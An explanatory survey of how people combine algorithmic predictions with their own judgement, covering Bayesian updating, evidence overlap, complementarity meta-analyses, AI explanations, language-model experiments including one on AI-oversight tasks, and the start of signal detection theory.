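# How people combine algorithmic predictions with their own judgement

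## What does it mean to use a prediction as information?

Algorithmic decision support means showing a person an algorithm's estimate of some unknown fact and leaving the decision to that person. A radiologist reads a chest X-ray alongside a program's estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail, and a loan officer sees an estimated chance of repayment. Here, "prediction" covers any such estimate, whether it is a number, a probability or a verdict such as "high risk", and whether it concerns the future or a present fact, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. In the simplest version, the person looks at the case, forms a view, sees the prediction and then decides. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists have all studied that last step but have asked rather different questions about it.

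How people use a formula's predictions matters because those predictions are usually at least as accurate as an expert's. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' judgement with simple statistical rules on matters such as parole violation. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), about 20 studies were available in 1954, and the rule did at least as well as the experts in every one. In the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl later collected themselves, the rule was clearly more accurate in 64, about as accurate as the experts in 64, and less accurate in 8. In most of these studies the experts had all the data the rule used and more, so the extra information did not by itself make them more accurate.

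Experts can know things that a formula leaves out. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells Meehl's example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. The broken leg is private information, meaning something useful for the decision that the person knows and the algorithm does not use.

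Private information is hard to demonstrate from records. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for it among emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom hospitals use a risk score built from nine inputs. Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still correlated with who later came to harm, but this could be because the doctors made better use of the nine inputs. A stricter test compares patients whose nine inputs are identical, since a doctor who can tell those patients apart must be using other information. This test also pointed towards private information, but the evidence was only suggestive because the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of which had only a handful of patients.

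Meehl compared experts' predictions with those made by a rule. A doctor who can see a risk score is in a different position, because the score is one more thing the doctor knows about the patient.

### Three responses to a prediction

The doctor can adopt the prediction as the final estimate or move only part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure this movement by the weight on advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the prediction. Someone who starts at 0.7, sees a prediction of 0.8 and ends at 0.75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the prediction gives a weight of 0, and adopting it gives 1.

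The remaining possibility is to infer from the prediction. The doctor asks what evidence it is based on, how good that evidence is, and how much of it they had already taken into account. They might then adopt the prediction, ignore it, settle between it and their own estimate, or revise their estimate past it.

We can't tell from one final estimate whether a person used the prediction as information. A doctor who ends at 0.75 may have thought hard about the algorithm's sources, or may split the difference with every number on the screen. We can distinguish the two only by changing how informative the prediction is and checking whether the doctor's response changes too.

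### Bayes' rule in odds form

Inference of this kind has a standard arithmetic, and it is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.8 becomes 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. A piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

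$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much the starting probability matters. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor flags 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70 (its likelihood ratio). Because the odds start at 1 to 999, the probability of disease after a flag is still only 6.5%. An AI with the same two rates does no better alone. But if both flag the same patient, and their errors are independent, the odds are multiplied by 70 twice and the probability reaches 83.1%.

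A prediction such as "0.8" is also evidence, and we can work out its likelihood ratio if the predictor is calibrated. This means that its probabilities match the frequencies, so 80% of the cases to which it gives 0.8 turn out positive. Suppose half of the patients have the condition, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A calibrated prediction of 0.8 raises the odds to 4 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

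### One pair of numbers, several right answers

Suppose a doctor has examined such a patient and puts the probability of the condition at 0.7. The AI's prediction is 0.8. Both are calibrated, and the base rate is 50%. What probability should the doctor now assign to it?

Averaging gives 0.75. One drawback of averaging, which Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) emphasize in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, is that an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately. The colleague reaches the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has confirmed the answer.

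If the doctor and the AI in the main example drew on entirely separate evidence, the correct step is to multiply. The doctor's odds are 7 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1, and the product is about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Easwaran and colleagues write the same calculation in probabilities, with $p$ for one party's belief and $q$ for the other's:

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)} = \frac{0.56}{0.56 + 0.06} \approx 0.90$$

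On the weight-on-advice scale this is a weight of about 2, which someone who thinks only of moving towards the prediction would never reach.

Now suppose the AI had already made proper use of everything the doctor saw, and had added some laboratory results. The doctor's 0.7 then adds no information to the AI's 0.8, so the doctor should adopt 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which two people agree on a probability and then one of them gathers more evidence. The other should accept whatever new probability that person reports.

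These answers differ because of overlap, the extent to which the person and the algorithm rely on the same evidence. With overlap, the multiplication has to divide out whatever both numbers already contain:

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{doctor's odds} \times \text{AI's odds}}{\text{odds from what they share}}$$

The information they share always includes the base rate. The base rate didn't affect the product above only because its odds were 1 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If each friend gives Saturday a 0.8 chance of sun, they have only repeated a base rate they all knew, but multiplying their odds would make sun look nearly certain.

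Shared evidence about the patient works the same way. Suppose the doctor and the AI both used the X-ray, which on its own multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the rest of their evidence is separate. The combined odds are 9.3 divided by 1.5, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. Now suppose the AI used only the X-ray, while the doctor read the same X-ray equally well and also examined the patient. The shared evidence then accounts for all of the AI's 4 to 1 odds. Dividing 9.3 by 4 gives about 2.3 to 1, which is the doctor's original probability of 0.70, so the doctor should give the prediction no weight.

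The correct combined estimate can even be lower than both the doctor's and the AI's. If the X-ray they both saw favours the condition by 6 to 1, each must also have separate evidence against the condition, or their estimates would be higher. Combining all the evidence gives a probability of 0.61.

Squared error is a common measure of how serious this mistake is. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is scored as 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Lower values are better. These are the expected squared errors for the original pair of numbers.

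| Response | Final belief | Separate evidence (right answer 0.90) | AI used all the doctor saw (right answer 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prediction | 0.70 | 0.1287 | 0.1700 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.1109 | 0.1625 |
| Adopt the prediction | 0.80 | 0.0981 | 0.1600 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.90 | 0.0874 | 0.1707 |

Multiplying is the best response when the AI's evidence is separate from the doctor's. When the AI has already used the doctor's evidence, multiplying is slightly worse than ignoring the prediction. Averaging is better than ignoring the prediction in both cases, though it is the best response in neither. This may be part of its appeal to someone who doesn't know which case applies.

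A better argument for averaging than caution is that two people may look at the same evidence and disagree only because each reads it imperfectly. Easwaran and colleagues consider two equally skilled meteorologists who study the same complicated data and arrive at 0.55 and 0.45 for rain. The sensible conclusion is 0.5, because the gap between their numbers is noise and averaging reduces noise. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that forecasters usually differ because they hold or use different information. The average is then under-confident, meaning too close to one half, even when each forecast is calibrated. An AI trained on hundreds of thousands of images and a doctor who has met the patient seem more like these forecasters than like the two meteorologists, although both kinds of disagreement can occur in the same case.

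### Why the numbers alone cannot settle it

Two probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.8, don't show how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a basket holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin land heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The combined answer is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip but 4/5 if they watched separate flips, even though their reports are identical in both cases.

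*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a formal version of this difficulty. Any fixed rule that converts two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will in some situation be less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whichever party is more confident. A rule can do this badly because calibration holds across all of a predictor's cases taken together. When an AI gives a probability of 95%, it may be right 95% of the time overall but far less often in the cases where the doctor disagrees. The one exception is that a rule can safely defer to a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no further evidence could change the answer.

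The theorem rules out a method of combination that works everywhere without knowledge of how the two sets of judgements relate, but combination may still work where that relationship is known. A hospital could learn it by recording both opinions and the eventual diagnosis for many patients. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a person can easily compare an AI's outputs with their own beliefs, while observations of the truth are harder to obtain. Frequent agreement is therefore easy to notice, but it is also easy to mistake for accuracy, since two parties can agree because both are right or because the same shadow on the film misled them both.

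Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a pool of separate cues and measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI draws on ten equally informative cues and the doctor knows six of them, the overlap is 0.6. At an overlap of 1, the AI gives the doctor no new evidence, however accurate it is on its own. They also argue that overlap depends more on the field than on the software. If each new generation of an AI gathers more cues at random from the same pool, the proportion that doctors already know stays roughly constant while accuracy improves. New sensors or newly digitised records would change the pool and therefore the overlap. This result comes from a stylised model, but it gives a reason to doubt that a better AI automatically gives a doctor more new information.

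### Why a correct reasoner cannot lose by looking

Once the overlap is known, the calculation has one correct answer. The Bayesian benchmark is the belief or decision someone would reach by combining all the available information correctly by the rules of probability. Some researchers use a narrower standard. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a rational agent who sees both the human judgement and the model's prediction and must choose one of them. For the doctor above, that standard gives 0.80 even when the full benchmark is 0.90.

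A person who meets the full benchmark can't, on average, be worse off for seeing a free prediction. Suppose a doctor believes that each of 100 patients has a 0.7 probability of having a condition, and 70 of them do have it. The doctor must decide whether to treat each patient, and treating someone without the condition is as bad as not treating someone who has it. Without an AI, the doctor treats everyone and is right 70 times.

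The doctor now has an AI that uses separate evidence and correctly classifies 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones. It flags 56 of the sick patients and 6 of the healthy ones. Of the 38 it does not flag, 14 are sick and 24 are healthy. The doctor treats only the flagged patients and is right in 80 of the 100 cases.

With a weaker AI, correct only 60% of the time, the unflagged group contains 28 sick patients and 18 healthy ones. Treating them is still the better choice, so a correct reasoner treats everyone as before and is right 70 times out of 100. The prediction neither helps nor harms this reasoner. A doctor who always followed it would be right only 60 times, and the ten additional errors would come from how the doctor used the prediction, since ignoring it would have avoided them.

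The same argument works in general. For every prediction that might appear, a correct reasoner picks the best act given that prediction, and can still pick the act they would have chosen without it. Averaged over the possible predictions, their results therefore cannot be worse than if they had always chosen that act. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

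The result treats the prediction as free by ignoring the time and attention it takes to read, and it assumes that seeing the prediction doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. It also holds on average, not for each patient, since a good prediction will sometimes mislead. The most demanding condition is that the person deciding must be right about how reliable the AI is and how its evidence relates to their own, and few doctors could say either. So when free predictions make decisions worse on average, people are misusing them, in a broad sense that includes honest mistakes about what the AI is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists and stayed neutral on whether such errors come from updating beliefs incorrectly or from updating correctly on mistaken beliefs about the AI.

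Amin and colleagues express the benefit a person actually gets from an AI as the value of its new information minus a penalty for misuse. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines that value as the expected gain from ideal use of the additional information over ideal use of the existing information. In the last column of the table, for example, proper use of the prediction would have lowered the doctor's expected error by 0.0100, but double counting added 0.0107, so the expected error rose by 0.0007.

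### Two ways of studying the question

One body of research, mostly in computer science, measures how accurate people are alone, how accurate the AI is alone, and how accurate people's final decisions are when they can see the AI's prediction. The last measure is called team performance. If it exceeds the accuracy of the person alone, the AI has achieved augmentation. If it also exceeds the accuracy of the AI alone, the result is complementarity, which Peng and colleagues call the gold standard of the field. These measures are directly useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, and they don't require a theory of how people reached their decisions. But because they don't track how people used the prediction, they can't explain a poor result. A team may score badly because its members ignored a useful prediction, because they trusted a useless one, or because the prediction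 contained little new information.

The other approach, from psychology and economics, models how beliefs change. Researchers ask people for a probability without the prediction and again with it, then compare their answers with a Bayesian benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues, who fitted such a model to radiologists' reports, distinguish three errors. Automation neglect means giving the prediction too little weight relative to one's own information, and automation bias means giving it too much. Signal dependence neglect means treating the prediction as independent of one's own information when it is not. The doctor who goes to 0.90 makes this error, because the AI had already used the examination findings. This approach can help explain a bad decision, but it requires an accurate benchmark, which is difficult to establish outside a laboratory. Nobody can list everything a radiologist noticed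 in an image, so researchers have to infer the value of that private evidence from the estimates the radiologist gave without the AI.

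## Do people with AI predictions outperform people or AI alone?

In the usual engineering experiment, researchers take a set of cases they already know the right answers to, and score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Both tasks showed augmentation, since people did better with the AI than without it. Only the bird task showed complementarity, because on hotel reviews the AI did better alone than with a person deciding.

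If $L$ stands for average error, the two tests are:

$$\text{augmentation: } L_{\text{team}} < L_{\text{person}} \qquad\quad \text{complementarity: } L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

AI can help people a lot even when the combination fails the complementarity test. People gained 14 percentage points from it on hotel reviews, where the combination failed, and 9 on birds, where it passed. Which test matters depends on the alternative. If the law requires a judge to decide, the alternative to a judge with a risk score is a judge without one, so augmentation is the relevant test. If a company could let the software decide alone, the relevant test is complementarity.

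### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

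The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the team's average accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

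| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks that involved deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks that involved creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

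On average, then, there was augmentation but no complementarity. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options. The figure for creating content, such as text or images, is significantly higher than the figure for decisions, but it comes from only 34 effect sizes and might be zero.

When the person was stronger than the AI, the better of the two was the person, so the 0.46 in the table also measures augmentation, the gain over the person alone. When the AI was stronger, augmentation was 0.74. People therefore gained more from AIs that were better than they were, but those AIs were also harder for the combination to outperform.

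Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The losses with a stronger AI don't require this explanation, since someone who follows a better adviser only some of the time will usually perform between their own level and the adviser's. But following a weaker adviser indiscriminately should make someone perform worse, so the gains with a weaker AI suggest that people could often tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

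These averages are a weak guide to how any particular system will perform. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the complementarity results. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, most of which remain unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the augmentation results, so 0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs in the complementarity results.

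A more basic objection is that average accuracy may be the wrong measure. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an earlier draft argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors. An AI could be more accurate on average while a human supervisor still prevented the worst mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this would be a good reason to include people, and recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are. However, the more recent experiments below give little reason to expect that people will catch an AI's errors.

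### Where a team's advantage can come from

A person and an AI together can beat the better of the two only if the weaker one is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong, or if together they can reach answers that neither had. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces such differences between people and AI to two sources. One is information asymmetry, which includes cases where one has private information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while a driving assistant can use laser sensor data that the driver doesn't have. The other is capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but process it differently. An AI may detect tiny variations in an image that a person would miss, and a person may understand what caused them.

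Two experiments tested whether people and AI can do better together when they differ in information or ability. In the first, people estimated house prices with help from an AI. Both had a table of data about each house, but only the people could see a photograph. In the second, people classified images with help from AIs whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference increased the room for improvement and the improvement that people achieved. In both experiments, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and AI alone.

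Hemmer and colleagues measure the two separately. In their example of 25 cases, the AI alone makes 13 errors, the person alone makes 15, and both are wrong on 5 of the same cases. The complementarity potential is 13, the number of errors made by the better member, here the AI. The team could correct 8 of these by choosing the person's answer over the AI's. It could correct the other 5 only by reaching an answer that neither had proposed. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that detects no tumour might together reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. If the team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone, it has realised 31% of the potential.

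### When a combination beats both

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show how much a team's error can vary when the errors of the person alone and the algorithm alone stay fixed. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Half of the patients are type 1 and half are type 2, and the doctor may rely on the algorithm more for one type than for the other. If the weight on the doctor is 0.9, the team's error is nine tenths of the way from the algorithm's error to the doctor's.

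| | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the wrong way round | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Sensible weights | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Sensible weights, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

The same pair of solo scores is thus compatible with a team worse than both members, a team between them, and complementarity.

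The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. For patients of type $i$, let $h_i$ be the doctor's error, $a_i$ the algorithm's, and $w_i$ the weight on the doctor. The team's error is then $a_i + w_i(h_i - a_i)$. Averaged over patients, this is lower than the algorithm's error exactly when the average of $w_i(a_i - h_i)$ is positive. If the algorithm is better overall, so that its average error $A$ is below the doctor's average error $H$, this is equivalent to

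$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,\, a-h) \;>\; \bar{w}\,(H-A)$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. The covariance on the left measures how closely the doctor's influence tracks the doctor's advantage. The right-hand side is the price of giving any influence to the member who is worse on average. In the example, that price is 0.125. Sensible weights alone give a covariance of 0.100, which isn't enough, but with larger differences between doctor and algorithm the covariance rises to 0.175.

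Complementarity is therefore impossible if the person gives the AI the same weight in every case, because the covariance is then zero. It is also impossible if either the person or the AI is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

Complementarity also creates a fairness problem. Donahue and colleagues prove that it always makes at least one group worse off than it was with the person alone. For every group to gain, the algorithm would have to be better than the person for every group, and then the team could not beat the algorithm. In the last row of the table, the doctor's error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 without the algorithm to 0.46 with it.

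The impossibility results assume that the team's error on each type of case lies between its members' errors, so they don't apply to everyone who combines a prediction with their own estimate. The assumption is reasonable for someone who picks one of two verdicts, but combining two numerical estimates can produce a smaller error than either has. If a house is worth 300,000 and the estimates are 280,000 and 320,000, their average is exactly right. A doctor who correctly multiplies odds from separate evidence can also expect a smaller error than either the doctor or the AI would have alone.

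Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter definition of complementarity, which compares the team with whichever member did better on each case. In the example of 25 cases, this lowers the benchmark from 13 errors to 5. Ferrario proves that, in general, someone who only chooses between the two answers can match this benchmark but never beat it. The benchmark is useful as an upper limit on what such choices can achieve, but it seems too strict as a test of complementarity, since a team that cut the AI's 13 errors to 6 would fail.

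### Counting overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give conditions that a hospital could check with its own records. For each case, it needs to know whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they share. The team can then differ from the AI only when the person overrides it:

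$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = \text{share of helpful overrides} - \text{share of harmful overrides}$$

Overriding the AI helps if the AI was wrong and harms if it was right. The team beats the AI alone if overrides help more often than they harm, and it beats the person alone if switching to the AI's answer helps more often than it harms. Complementarity requires both. These conditions only count outcomes, so they can't explain why someone overrides well or badly, but they show which decisions to examine.

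Campagner and colleagues applied the method to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. They found complementarity in three. Clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four, the same pattern as in the meta-analysis. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting its errors.

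Counts from four studies in which clinicians with AI predictions did worse than the AI alone suggest that this was mainly because clinicians ignored good predictions. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases (91%) where they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 46 of the 284 cases (16%) where they were wrong and the AI was right. The pattern was milder in the other three studies, where clinicians kept 85% to 86% of their correct answers and changed 34% to 41% of their incorrect ones. All four studies used simulated AIs, which clinicians may treat differently from software they know.

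### Appropriate reliance

Many researchers describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues require that people who are initially wrong switch to the AI's correct answer more than half the time, and that people who are initially right keep their answer more than half the time when the AI is wrong.

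Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee complementarity. Suppose the AI is right and the person is wrong in 19 cases, and the person switches in 10 of them. In 5 other cases the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the person holds firm in 3. This meets both requirements, but the person makes 11 errors across the 24 cases, while the AI alone would have made 5. Complementarity can also occur without appropriate reliance. In one of the endoscopy studies, when clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 174 times and kept their answer 345 times. Yet they scored 84% with the AI, compared with 83% without it and 80% for the AI alone.

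The definition also relies on hindsight. It counts following a wrong AI prediction as a failure of reliance, even if the AI is usually right in such cases and following it was sensible.

### Do explanations help?

In experiments where an AI explained its predictions, people with the AI did better than people alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone did better still in nearly all of them. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. With so large a gap, people had few chances to improve on the AI. For several years, explanations had seemed the obvious way to help people tell good predictions from bad ones, since people could reject predictions whose reasons made no sense, and the gains over people alone had appeared to support this.

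Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave an argument for an answer to a logic question. Participants could earn a bonus for high scores on the reviews, but not by copying the AI's answers.

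In every team, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, participants scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not change accuracy significantly (88%). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People seem to have treated the explanations as arguments for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

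Riedl and Weidmann (2026) later re-analysed these data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. The gains came almost entirely from questions that the AI got right, and were only 21% to 38% of what people would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, complementarity held up for the reviews but not for the logic test, which had only 20 questions. So the original success depended partly on which questions the researchers chose and how often the AI was wrong.

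Later evidence still doesn't show that explanations help. The meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for social projects. Evaluators who saw a language model's recommendations were more likely to make the choices it recommended, and written explanations increased this further, especially when the model recommended rejection. Explanations might work better if they focused on what the person doesn't already know, as a technique from the Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) aims to do.

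### Experiments with language models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's leading language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. Newer models are more accurate and can do more than show a prediction, so the averages from those experiments may not apply to them.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that chose between the two answers according to their confidence was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

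Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. This is technically complementarity, but the margin is less than one question in a test set of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

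Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 harder items related to overseeing AI systems, such as detecting deception or unsafe plans. People and AI were closer in accuracy on these items. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. None of the automatic methods for choosing between them came close to 78.0% on average.

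People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had its assistance. When groups saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items that Sonnet alone got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A different method, in which Google's Gemini broke each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone. This narrowly passes the complementarity test, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. If people are involved to catch the AI's errors, as the referee argued, that is a poor result despite the higher overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect, and that on some tasks the assistants lacked the web search available to the models tested alone.

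Conversation with an AI has produced better results than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two older language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann did not find this improvement with the one-way advice in Bansal's experiment.

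A person talking with an AI can supply missing information, ask it to repeat a step and object to a mistake. The AI's answer then depends partly on what the person knows, which makes it possible for them to solve cases that neither could solve alone. This differs from reading a fixed prediction, so success at it doesn't show that people now use predictions better.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) also found that people who ordered stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than people without it or the model alone, whichever did better. The people without the language model still had recommendations from a conventional algorithm, as did the model, so the comparison concerns the benefit of adding a language model to existing decision support. The result comes from only three simulated demand patterns.

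### Is complementarity a useful score?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise the use of complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, as a yes-or-no standard. They argue that it lacks a theory of how a person and an AI combine their answers, so a pass or a fail doesn't show what went well or badly. Checking it requires the right answers, which a doctor doesn't have when making a decision. It is also purely relative, so a bad doctor with a bad AI can pass if they do slightly better together. It ignores how large the gain is and what it took to achieve.

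Their defence gives complementarity a smaller role. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. A patient can't check a diagnosis, but can ask whether this kind of doctor, using this AI in this way, has a good record. Past complementarity is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable, alongside others such as proper validation, training and monitoring. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, since nobody can improve on a perfect AI, and it isn't sufficient either.

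This defence answers the complaint that the score is unavailable when the decision is made, because a track record is available then. It is a less convincing reason for the patient to care about complementarity. A patient wants to know how often the team is right, and the team's accuracy already measures that. Complementarity also means that either the doctor or the AI alone would have been right less often, which matters more to the hospital deciding whether to employ both. The defence also doesn't supply the missing explanation, since a good record is compatible with many ways of using a prediction.

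Ferrario and colleagues do offer a direct remedy for the neglect of size and cost. They subtract the cost of the collaboration from the gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{AI}}) - L_{\text{team}} - \lambda c$$

Here $c$ is the cost, for example in minutes of a specialist's time, and $\lambda$ is the smallest reduction in error that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. If a team lowers the error rate from 20% to 18% but takes one extra minute per case, the collaboration is worthwhile only for a hospital whose $\lambda$ is less than two percentage points per minute. Their example is a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, while each extra round of checking takes up scarce expert time and delays court hearings.

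## How do people use aids that only say yes or no?

Many aids give a verdict without a probability. A smoke alarm sounds or stays silent, and a scanner marks a bag as dangerous or safe. Psychologists usually study such aids with simple tasks in which they control how much evidence the person and the aid each have, so they can calculate how well an ideal user would do. Their main tool, signal detection theory, separates how well someone can tell two states apart from how readily they say "yes", whereas an accuracy score mixes the two.

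### Signal detection theory

Suppose a security screener looks for knives in X-ray images of bags. The screener forms an impression of how knife-like the most suspicious shape in each image is, which we can treat as a number. Bags with knives tend to produce higher numbers, but some umbrellas look like knives and some knives lie at odd angles, so the numbers for bags with and without knives overlap. The theory represents these two sets of numbers as bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the screener's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). A screener with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 5 hardly ever makes a mistake.

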